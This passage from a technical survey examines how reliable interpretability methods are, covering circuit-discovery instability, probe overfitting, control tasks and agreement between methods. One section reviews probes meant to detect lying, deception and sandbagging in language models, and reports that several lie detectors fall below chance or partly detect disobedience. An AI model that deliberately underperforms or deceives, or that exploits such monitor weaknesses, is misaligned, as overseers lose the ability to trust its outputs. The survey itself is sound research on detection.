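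The only perfect score in the table, for GPT-2 small on the agreement task, comes from one-edge circuits. The resampled circuits always agreed because the same edge scored highest every time. This result may also be faulty. The reported KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is 0 for these circuits, which would make their outputs identical to the full model's, yet their answers differ on 6% to 8% of prompts. Without this row, the mean overlap under bootstrapping falls from 0.56 to 0.50, and no combination of model and task reaches 0.8.

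Many of the circuits also fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. On indirect objects, the Llama-Instruct circuits gave the full model's answer on only 31% of prompts. The instability of circuits that fail is weak evidence about circuits that work, because the search may have stopped before it reached the edges that matter. But this can't explain all of the instability, since the circuits with higher error in the table don't consistently overlap less. Llama's agreement circuits have the highest error and are among the more stable, while its Greater-Than circuits have a low error and are among the least stable.

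The Greater-Than circuits raise a more basic doubt. The sizes and overlaps allow one to work out how many edges they share:

| Llama-Instruct circuit for Greater-Than | Edges | Shared with the 28-edge circuit | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, sum of scores, mean ablation | 28 | 28 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG, sum of scores, patching | 16 | 16 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, median of scores, patching | 10 | 3 | 0.20 |

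Changing the ablation only removed edges from the circuit. Replacing the sum with a median, while still using patching, produced a 10-edge circuit that has the same error as the 16-edge one but shares at most 3 edges with it. One explanation may be that the model has redundant mechanisms for the task and each circuit captures one of them. Méloux and colleagues favour a similar explanation, noting that the data may not determine a unique circuit.

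The other explanation is that neither circuit does much, and the score mostly reflects how often the model's output stays the same when nearly all of the model is ablated. The indirect-object results suggest this. Five Llama-Instruct circuits with 3, 6, 7, 9 and 12 edges all have an error of 0.69 under patching. The error changes only with the kind of ablation, to 0.72 or 0.82. The pattern is similar in GPT-2 small, though the errors are lower. A 20-edge circuit has an error of 0.11, and a five-edge circuit that shares only one edge with it has an error of 0.10.

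Testing an empty circuit would show whether the two nearly disjoint Greater-Than circuits are evidence of redundancy, but Méloux and colleagues don't report this baseline. The circuits' identical errors of 0.20 would be strong evidence if an empty circuit scored 0.60, but no evidence if it also scored 0.20. The test takes one run per prompt.

A narrower result still holds. The edges that EAP-IG ranks in the top few dozen depend heavily on the sample of prompts and on details of the method. This is a problem for any paper that lists such edges as the mechanism, whether or not the circuits work. Whether larger circuits with proven faithfulness are equally unstable is a separate question.

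### Larger samples and different sentences

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026), written partly in reply to Méloux and colleagues, finds that part of the instability is avoidable. Its method, CEAP, replaces EAP-IG's scores with conductance, the weighted version described earlier.

They prove that when components' effects add up, conductance ranks the components correctly but EAP-IG may not. For example, let y = x² as before, with x going from 0 to 1, and let the metric be y² + 0.8x, where y and x stand for two edges. The exact effects of y and x are 1 and 0.8. With unlimited steps, conductance gives these values, while EAP-IG gives 0.67 and 0.8, reversing their order.

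The proof is about bias, so it doesn't show that CEAP's circuits will vary less between samples. To test this, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits at a range of sizes, in models up to Pythia-2.8B. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, with similar faithfulness and the same amount of computation.

They also found variation that no estimator can remove. They identified a circuit for each prompt and compared the circuits across sentence templates. For agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them.

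Averaging hides this real variation. If half of the prompts use edge A with an effect of 1 and the other half use edge B with an effect of 1, both edges average 0.5. With enough prompts, the standard errors become tiny and the bootstrap overlap approaches 1, even though no prompt uses the circuit that contains both edges. A histogram of the per-prompt effects would reveal the two groups, which a standard error cannot do. Wu and colleagues conclude that a circuit covering every way of phrasing a task may be unattainable because the possible templates are endless. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, since many templates might share a few circuits, but it is a good reason to report results for each template.

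Some of the spread between prompts is an artefact of how the score is calculated. On one agreement prompt, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges and rose to about 80 when the circuit grew. Wu and colleagues traced such extremes to prompts on which the full model's effect is close to zero, as in the earlier two-prompt example. Before division by that effect, the discrepancies tended to be smaller on those prompts than on others.

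### What to report in place of one overlap

A single threshold for the Jaccard index treats circuits of different sizes unequally. Two ten-edge circuits pass the 0.8 standard if they share nine edges (9/11 = 0.82), but fail if they share eight (8/12 = 0.67). Two 1,000-edge circuits can each have 111 edges that the other lacks and still pass. The index also gives a borderline edge the same weight as the most important one, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. It measures only repeatability, so an estimator that makes the same mistake every time will score well.

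It helps to compare overlaps with chance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analytic choices for one task in GPT-2 small and found an instability of 0.27 for circuits of a fixed size, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. The circuits were more stable than chance, though not by a huge margin on this measure.

Reporting how often each edge is selected is more informative. When Méloux and colleagues varied everything at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, the 330 resulting circuits used only 464 of the 32,491 edges. The edge from MLP 10 to the output appeared in 92% of the circuits, while about half of the 464 edges appeared in fewer than 10%. A paper could reasonably call the MLP 10 edge part of the mechanism and leave open whether the rarely selected edges belong to it. *CIRCUS* (2026) turns this into a method by sorting edges into core, contingent and noise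 according to their selection rates across configurations. These rates depend on which configurations the researcher includes, so a sweep over defining settings should be kept separate from a bootstrap.

Bootstrapping over prompts takes little extra compute or storage. Each prompt's scores stay the same when the prompts are resampled, so a researcher can store them once and average them again for each resample. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, the stored scores take up about 130 megabytes.

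### Guarantees for circuits

An error bar describes what usually happens when the data change. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, instead try to prove that a few changes to the data can't alter the result. Their procedure works with any method of finding circuits:

1. Delete each prompt at random with probability d, and find a circuit from those that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and record how often each component is selected.
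3. Keep a component if its selection rate is above a threshold q, such as 95%, and certify it as outside the circuit if its rate is below 1 − q. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out.

Suppose someone now changes r of the prompts. A run can come out differently only if it keeps at least one of them, which happens with probability at most 1 − dʳ. A selection rate above q therefore stays above q − (1 − dʳ), and this is at least one half as long as

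r ≤ log(1.5 − q) / log d.

With d = 0.6 and q = 0.95, the right side is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one changed prompt. To cover five changes at the same threshold, each run must delete about 89% of the prompts. The largest guarantee Anani and colleagues report covers 59 changes, which requires deleting at least 98.8% of the prompts at any threshold. The original dataset must be large for the remaining 1% to yield a sensible circuit.

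By this argument, a certified component will still be selected in a majority of the runs. Anani and colleagues state their theorem more strongly, as if the procedure would certify the same components on the changed data, but it may not. Suppose the method selects a component whenever at least one of six particular prompts survives. With d = 0.6, this happens in 95.3% of runs, so the procedure certifies the component. Replacing one of the six with an irrelevant prompt lowers the rate to 92.2%, and the procedure abstains.

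In GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the underlying method, certified circuits matched the best accuracy of ordinary ones with fewer edges. They needed 12.9% of the model's edges instead of 30% for indirect objects, and 1% instead of 4% for Greater-Than. These figures use the best values of d and q for each task, which somewhat favors the certified circuits. Storing intermediate results kept the computing time to about 2.4 times that of a single search. The certified circuit for indirect objects still had about 4,200 edges, some 200 times as many as Méloux and colleagues' circuits for the same task and model.

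Each bootstrap resample of 1,000 prompts leaves out about 368 of them, so the bootstrap shows the typical effect of a large change to the prompts. The guarantee covers the worst possible change, but only to a few prompts. Neither detects bias. If EAP-IG undervalues an edge on every prompt, it will leave that edge out of nearly every run, and the procedure will certify the omission.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) offers guarantees about how a circuit behaves rather than which components belong to it. The method joins a copy of the circuit to the full network and uses verification software to bound the largest possible difference between their outputs. One version covers every input within a small distance of the given ones. Another covers every set of replacement activations that inputs in a chosen region could produce, so the result doesn't depend on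 which replacement values the experimenter sampled. The researcher still chooses the region and the permitted difference. Exact bounds take a lot of computation, and so far Hadad and colleagues have applied the method only to small vision models.

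## Checks on probing results

One set of examples determines a probe's weights and another determines its score, and either set can make the result misleading. Even if a probe passes every check on its data, it may not support what researchers say about the model.

### Training a linear probe

Take a model's activation h at one layer and token position, and a property with two values, such as whether a statement is true. A linear probe computes

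p = σ(w · h + b),

where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns a score into a probability. Training leaves the model alone and picks the w and b that minimise

−(1/n) Σ log(probability of the correct label) + λ‖w‖².

The second term, regularisation, penalises large weights. Researchers then report the probe's accuracy or AUC on examples not used to train it. They usually take a high score to mean that the model represents the property, and call w the property's direction, for example the "truth direction".

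A linear probe's accuracy on its training examples is no evidence of what the activations encode when there are fewer training examples than weights. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers. Suppose a researcher takes 2,000 activations, none of which is a linear combination of the others, and labels each by tossing a coin. To score every "heads" +1 and every "tails" −1, the probe must satisfy 2,000 linear equations in 4,096 unknown weights. A solution always exists, so the probe can fit the coin tosses perfectly, although it would get only about 50% on new ones.

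The weights can also move in 4,096 − 2,000 = 2,096 independent directions without changing any training score. The penalty determines which of these solutions the training returns, so the "direction" partly depends on the penalty. Real studies often use similarly few examples. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained truth probes for this model on 700 to 1,400 statements per task.

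Testing on new examples solves the first problem but adds sampling error. If a probe gets 80% of 200 test items right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 points, so the 95% interval extends about 5.5 points either way. Narrowing it to one point either way takes about 6,150 items. Choosing the best layer on the same 200 items also inflates that layer's score. If 32 layers were equally good and their errors independent, the top score would be nearly 6 points too high. The real figure is smaller because the layers share test items. Choosing the layer on separate data avoids this inflation.

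### Which sweeps have a limit

| Setting | Limit the score should approach | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Score of the best probe of this type | Numerical |
| Training steps | Score at the minimum of the training loss | Numerical |
| Number of random seeds | Average over seeds | Numerical |
| Regularisation | None of interest when examples are few | Tuned on separate data |
| Probe capacity | Everything recoverable from the activations | Defining |
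| Layer | None | Defining |

For a probe, the number of training examples is the closest equivalent to a step size. If accuracy is still rising between 2,000 and 4,000 examples, the reported accuracy is lower than a probe of this type could reach with more data.

Reducing the regularization strength λ to zero lets the probe fit noise, so it is not a refinement in the same sense. It is more useful to show that the score barely changes when λ is ten times larger or smaller than the chosen value.

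A linear probe trained with a penalty has a single loss minimum, so every random seed should lead to the same weights. If the weights differ, training stopped too soon. A probe with hidden layers can end training at many different minima, so only the average result over seeds converges as more seeds are added.

Probing results do approach a limit as the probe's capacity grows, but researchers can learn little about the model from that limit. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Researchers therefore have to state the type of probe as part of their claim.

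### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. Because words recur, a probe can do well on new sentences by memorising each word's tag, which it couldn't do if every occurrence got a new random tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

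| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 points on the meaningless one. Training on fewer sentences or penalising large weights also improved selectivity on this task. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, did not reliably improve it.

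Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), and several studies had found the same. But control accuracy was also 6 points higher on the first layer, so its advantage may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

The value of a control task depends on which shortcut it imitates. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control rewards pure memorisation, because a word like "love" has one fixed tag in the control but can be a noun or a verb in real text. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on the control, which would have made it the least selective of those tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

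Researchers still use the method, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, presents it as the baseline for interpreting probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tailors the control more closely to the shortcut a probe is likely to use. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from the model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control shuffles labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the main results outperformed the control, by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

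### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a number of bits. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the activations. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.015 bits at p = 0.99. One version works as follows:

1. Send the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
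2. Train a probe on the labels sent so far and use it to send the next block, up to 0.2%.
3. Repeat, roughly doubling the amount each time, until all the labels are sent.

The total is the description length. It is low if the probe learns from few examples, so it condenses a sweep over training-set sizes into one number. The table gives results for ELMo using a probe with two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Kilobits, real | Kilobits, control |
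|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave the real tags a shorter description length.

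Description length was also more stable across seeds. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48% for the first layer and 97.31% for the second, and with another it was 97.38% and 97.48%. The test set had 56,684 words, which gives each accuracy an interval of about 0.13 percentage points either way, so neither difference is strong evidence that one layer is better. The two layers' description lengths stayed well apart over five seeds. However, description length combines how much a probe can recover with how quickly it learns. Researchers interested in only one of these should plot accuracy against the number of training examples.

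### How stable are truth and deception probes?

Much recent probing work tries to detect when a language model states something false or deceives its user. Random seeds seem to be a minor problem for this work, at least with simple probes. The best figures come from probes on image generators. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) fitted each probe three times with new seeds and new training subsets, and the standard deviation in accuracy was typically under 0.8 points and at most 3.5. Non-linear probes can vary more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found enough variation between seeds to make it worth training many probes and keeping the best. Its probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the standard designs, trained on short prompts, did poorly on long ones.

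The training data affect probing results more than the seed does. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, placed factual statements after a system prompt that called for either honesty or deception, and trained probes to tell which prompt the model had received. Across 2,000 probes for Gemma 2 9B, the wording of the two prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, the layer 2.7% and the choice of facts 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%. These percentages depend on how widely each setting was varied, and for Gemma, Natarajan and colleagues tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 out of 42, so the result can't show that the choice of layer hardly matters.

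When a probe fails on new data, either the activations no longer separate the classes or the probe has learned the wrong direction. Retraining on the new data can distinguish the two. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUC was only 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, but a probe trained on sandbagging examples reached 0.869, so the activations contained information that the first probe had missed. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, found that the activations themselves can separate the classes less well. They added typos to true and false statements, scrambled their word order or translated them, and trained new probes on each version. Even these retrained probes did worse as the statements became less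 like ordinary text.

Cosine similarity can be a misleading way to compare probe directions, because two probes with a negative cosine similarity can still produce highly correlated scores. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 1 and 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their cosine similarity is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. But the second coordinate varies so little that it barely affects the scores. Weighting each product of weights by the coordinate's variance gives the correlation between the scores, which is (1 − 0.04)/(1 + 0.04) = 0.92.

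Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, applied this weighting to Llama 3.3 70B, whose activations have 8,192 coordinates but fewer than 100 effective dimensions in the paper's data. The weighted similarity almost perfectly predicted how well a probe trained on one dataset would do on another (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary similarity was a much worse predictor (R² = 0.56). The weighted version can't be used to predict a probe's failure before there is data to test it on, because calculating it requires a second probe trained on the new dataset. It is still better than the ordinary version for comparing directions from two seeds or two halves of a dataset.

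A probe can also be stable because it has learned a shortcut, as the probe in the "the keys" example may have. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested earlier lie detectors on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, the true answers came from the model as a helpful assistant and the false ones from the model in character, so the system prompt alone was enough to tell them apart. They then placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

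| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| The same, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Two detectors that looked good fell below chance. The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, which was trained partly on cases where the false answer follows the instructions. Nearly all the earlier probes also failed when a true answer broke a formatting instruction and a false one followed it, which suggests that they partly detect disobedience.

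More data of the same kind would not have revealed this. No sweep can repair bad labels, either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

### What a layer sweep changed

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler tried to explain why truth probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones. At layer 12 of a Llama model, they found two directions that together separate true statements from false ones. One works for any statement, and the other reverses when the statement contains "not". They analysed only that layer, but presented the result as a universal account of how language models represent truth.

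Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,116 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and tested it on 478 others. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, meaning that they ranked the false statements above the true ones. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would produce the same result. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same data handled both kinds of statement.

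They also measured how much of the variance related to truth each of the two directions explained:

| Layer | Direction that reverses with "not" | General direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| Middle layers | Declining | Dominant |

The two directions cross over near layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property. The earlier measurement still holds for layer 12, but the general claim does not. Varying the training examples, the penalty or the seed at layer 7 probably would not have revealed the problem, because the probe there was already almost perfect on its own task.

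### Readable but unused

Suppose a network's activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and its output is simply h₁. If h₂ records whether the input is true, a probe for truth will reach 100% accuracy and stay there however many examples or seeds the researcher tries. Patching h₂ with any other value leaves the output unchanged. The probe's result has converged, and it correctly shows that the activation contains this information, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) likewise distinguishes estimation error, such as variation across seeds and datasets, from a mismatch between measurement and claim, such as treating readability as proof of computation.

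Real models may contain features that a probe can detect but that don't help produce correct answers. Ying and colleagues found a direction that classified statements with 85% to 100% accuracy in every domain they tried, from logic to insider trading. They then added directions of this kind to Llama-8B's activations and measured the gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers to factual questions. Directions specific to one domain widened the gap by 0.05 on average, but the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction may be useful for monitoring a model without helping to make its answers true.

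The effects are small, and the general direction also includes variation related to sycophancy, so this is weak evidence that the model ignores it. A more direct test would patch only the activation's component along the probe's direction, using the value from another input. Even a clear effect would need careful interpretation, because patching along a single direction can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

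## Agreement between methods and tests with known answers

Cross-method agreement means that two methods give the same answer, within a stated tolerance, for the same model and inputs. For example, a probe and a patching experiment might both identify layer 8. How much this agreement should increase our trust in the result depends on whether the methods could have been wrong in different ways.

Suppose two methods estimate the same quantity, each with a typical error of σ, and their errors have correlation ρ. Their answers then typically differ by

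σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

If two methods' errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the difference between their answers has standard deviation 1.41σ, so a researcher can estimate σ from how far apart the answers are. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.95, that figure falls to 0.32σ, and a researcher who assumes independence will estimate the error at less than a quarter of its true size. Errors become correlated when methods share gradients, prompts or a baseline. This may explain why two corrections to attribution patching differed by only 0.09 percentage points on Gemma while both appeared to be about 40% off.

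### Agreement that algebra guarantees

McCann's *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with 104,000 parameters to keep track of nested brackets. One test, with a threshold set in advance, required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of ablating each component. Over five training runs, attribution patching produced correlations between −0.63 and 0.59, while integrated gradients with 32 points produced correlations above 0.9995 in every run.

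Completeness guaranteed the second result. McCann moved one component at a time from its mean to its actual value and left the others alone, and the integral along that path equals the effect of mean-ablating the component. A network with random weights would also have passed. McCann acknowledges this and treats the match only as a check on the numerical integration. In the comparison on Pythia-70m, which covered six blocks, integrating with 32 points gave a correlation of 0.98. If the code is right, more points should bring it to 1.

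One version of the test that can give a negative result compares predictions from one training run with measurements from another, after aligning the two networks as closely as possible. In this version, the correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) collects several other cases in which methods coincide for similar reasons. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the input doubles the output, so the gradient is the same all along the line from zero to the input. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline therefore gives the same scores, at any number of steps, as multiplying the input by the gradient at the input. One form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network by fixed rules, also gives those scores. Showing all three heatmaps side by side would therefore provide no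 more evidence than showing one.

### The disagreement problem

People complain more about methods that disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), researchers interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods explain the same prediction differently. They then compared six attribution methods on tabular, text and image data. On a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of their 11 most important words.

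That measure is strict. If one method puts an extra word first and otherwise keeps the other's order, no position matches, even though the two lists share 10 of their 11 words. But other measures also showed disagreement. On a network that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On images, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was 0.001.

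Too few samples can't explain why the methods disagreed, because the methods had more or less converged. The researchers ran the sampling-based methods until more samples made no significant difference, or used far more samples than earlier work recommended.

On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently matched SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients matched the gradient multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed. This is expected from the formulas, because integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the input's distance from the baseline, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad have no such factor. A majority vote among the six methods would therefore partly reflect how many of them use similar formulas.

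Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a way of perturbing inputs and a definition of a missing feature. Shapley values show how much that definition can matter. Suppose the model is F = x₁, and that in the data x₂ always equals x₁ and both average zero. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1.

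If the program replaces a missing feature with a value drawn independently of the other feature, x₁ gets all the credit. If it instead draws values that fit the features still present, each feature gets 0.5, because knowing that x₂ = 1 is enough to know that the output is 1. Both results are exact, but only the first shows which input the model computes from, so a researcher who wants to know whether the model uses x₂ needs the independent draws. The 0.5 scores describe how well each input predicts the output.

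### Comparisons on language models

The problem also occurs in language models. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) ranked the same explanations for 10,880 commonsense questions with two attribution methods: a version of integrated gradients, and LIME, which perturbs the input and fits a linear model to the results. The methods agreed on the best explanation about a fifth of the time, the rate expected by chance with five explanations per question. Training a model to improve its scores under one method didn't improve its scores under the other.

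*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison for circuits. It uses three methods to find circuits in models that grade text. PEAP is a version of edge attribution patching that keeps track of token positions. LRPEAP differs from PEAP only in the rules of its backward pass. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) uses no gradients. It patches edges one at a time and removes those whose removal barely changes the output. The table gives the Jaccard index for circuits of up to 200 edges on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

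| Model | Methods | Overlap of edges | Overlap of components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | PEAP and LRPEAP | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PEAP and ACDC | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LRPEAP and ACDC | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-3-12B | PEAP and LRPEAP | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | PEAP and ACDC | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-3-12B | LRPEAP and ACDC | 0.05 | 0.29 |

An index of 0.31 means that two circuits of equal size share about 47% of their edges, and an index of 0.03 means they share about 6%. Even the lowest edge overlaps were several times larger than those of 99% of random edge sets. But PEAP and LRPEAP use the same prompts, the same forward pass and most of the same formula, so their agreement is weak support for either. Feldhus and colleagues write that the comparison with ACDC "points the same way", which seems fair for Gemma's components but generous for the edges. They used only ten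 pairs of prompts because ACDC is slow, so some of the mismatch may be noise.

Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in what the methods measure. PEAP and LRPEAP score every edge in the intact model, while ACDC tests each edge after it has already removed others. Suppose the output is 1 as long as at least one of two edges carries a signal. Patching either edge alone in the intact model changes nothing, so even exact scores are zero for both and the circuit includes neither. ACDC removes the first edge it tests and keeps the second, because removing both would change the output, so the edge it keeps depends on the order of testing.

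Two circuits can have different edges and do the same job. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found this in five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, using a task in which the model copies the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the same phrase. They ran ACDC separately on rare and common words and got circuits with different edges, but the edges found only with rare words also helped on common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance. Their test could have missed specialisation that changed accuracy by less than about one to three percentage points.

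They noticed this only because they kept exactly the edges in each circuit. A common shortcut, keeping every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and would have made all the circuits look good. When two methods return different circuits, it helps to run each circuit on the other's prompts before concluding that the methods disagree about the mechanism.

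A good comparison also includes the agreement expected by chance. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) compares connections picked out by a topological method with four circuit-finding procedures on eight sets of inputs. In 26 of the 32 comparisons, the procedure kept every connection that the topological method had picked out. A random selection of the same size would have done so with probability 0.002 to 0.12, depending on the inputs. Three of the four procedures are EAP or versions of EAP-IG, so the 26 matches are not all independent. But EAP-IG with the logit difference matched on all eight sets, which would be very unlikely by chance.

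The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) makes such comparisons easier by including methods from several families, so users can compare the circuits that different methods find. Three of its methods, EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP, are closely related, so a user who compared only those would learn much less than one who also included ACDC.

### How small networks learn group operations

A group operation combines two elements into a third. For example, shuffling five cards twice gives the same result as some single shuffle. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards and therefore only 14,400 pairs of shuffles, so a researcher can avoid sampling error by running a small network on every pair.

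Researchers nevertheless came to opposite conclusions about how small networks learn such tasks. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained the networks in terms of matrices that represent the group's elements. Stander and colleagues (2024) explained them in terms of cosets, which are shifted copies of a smaller group inside the larger one. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2025) then fitted the two accounts into one framework and found that each was partly right. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recount that the first two papers both passed peer review and looked credible, but that their results could not be compared directly because their experimental methods differed.

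A third explanation settled this by showing where each of the others held. Refining either set of measurements probably would not have settled it.

### States that single patches never reach

Two explanations can also agree on all existing measurements because nobody has taken the ones on which they differ. Kadu and colleagues work through an example from activation patching in which head A feeds into head B, and the numbers a and b summarise their outputs. In the simplest case, B responds linearly, so b = ma + c whenever B computes its output normally.

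Patching A moves a and b together along that line. Patching B changes b and leaves a at its clean value, a₀. Single patches therefore reach only two lines in the plane of possible states, and the expression

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero on both of them. Adding any multiple of it to a proposed mechanism leaves every prediction about single patches unchanged.

For example, let m = 1, c = 0 and a₀ = 0. An additive mechanism outputs a + b, and an interacting one outputs a + b + a(b − a).

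| Experiment | a | b | Additive | Interacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch both | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Patching B alone raises the output by 2 under either mechanism. Once A has changed, the same patch adds 2 if the mechanism is additive (from 1 to 3) but 4 if it is interacting (from 0 to 4). All accurate methods for estimating the effects of single patches would converge and agree with each other, but they would not distinguish the two mechanisms, which only the last two experiments can do.

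Single patches leave more undetermined as the number of heads grows. A cubic polynomial in two heads' outputs has 10 coefficients. With linear connections, single patches supply 7 independent constraints, which leaves 30% of the degrees of freedom open. With five heads, there are 56 coefficients and 16 constraints, which leaves 71% open. If B instead depends on A through a softmax, no polynomial term is completely undetectable.

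In 185 recorded runs of real networks (GPT-2 small and two Qwen models), the states scattered around the lines, so single patches always gave some information about the hidden term. But in 171 of those runs, the term was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when Kadu and colleagues patched both sites at once.

They also tried to estimate the missing results without running the experiments. They fitted a cubic to single-patch data from the indirect-object circuit and used it to predict how much patching the earlier head would change the later head's effect. The typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting no change.

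A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found only small changes. But a typical run in the original experiment contained a state where the change reached 17% of the head's usual effect. Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory because a planned comparison with unrelated heads failed. Most of those heads' interactions were too close to rounding error to measure.

### Null models

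In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gathers comparable results from neural networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) randomised a network and found that some saliency maps still looked plausible. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on random transformers and found features that looked interpretable. Others have found circuits and causal explanations in random networks.

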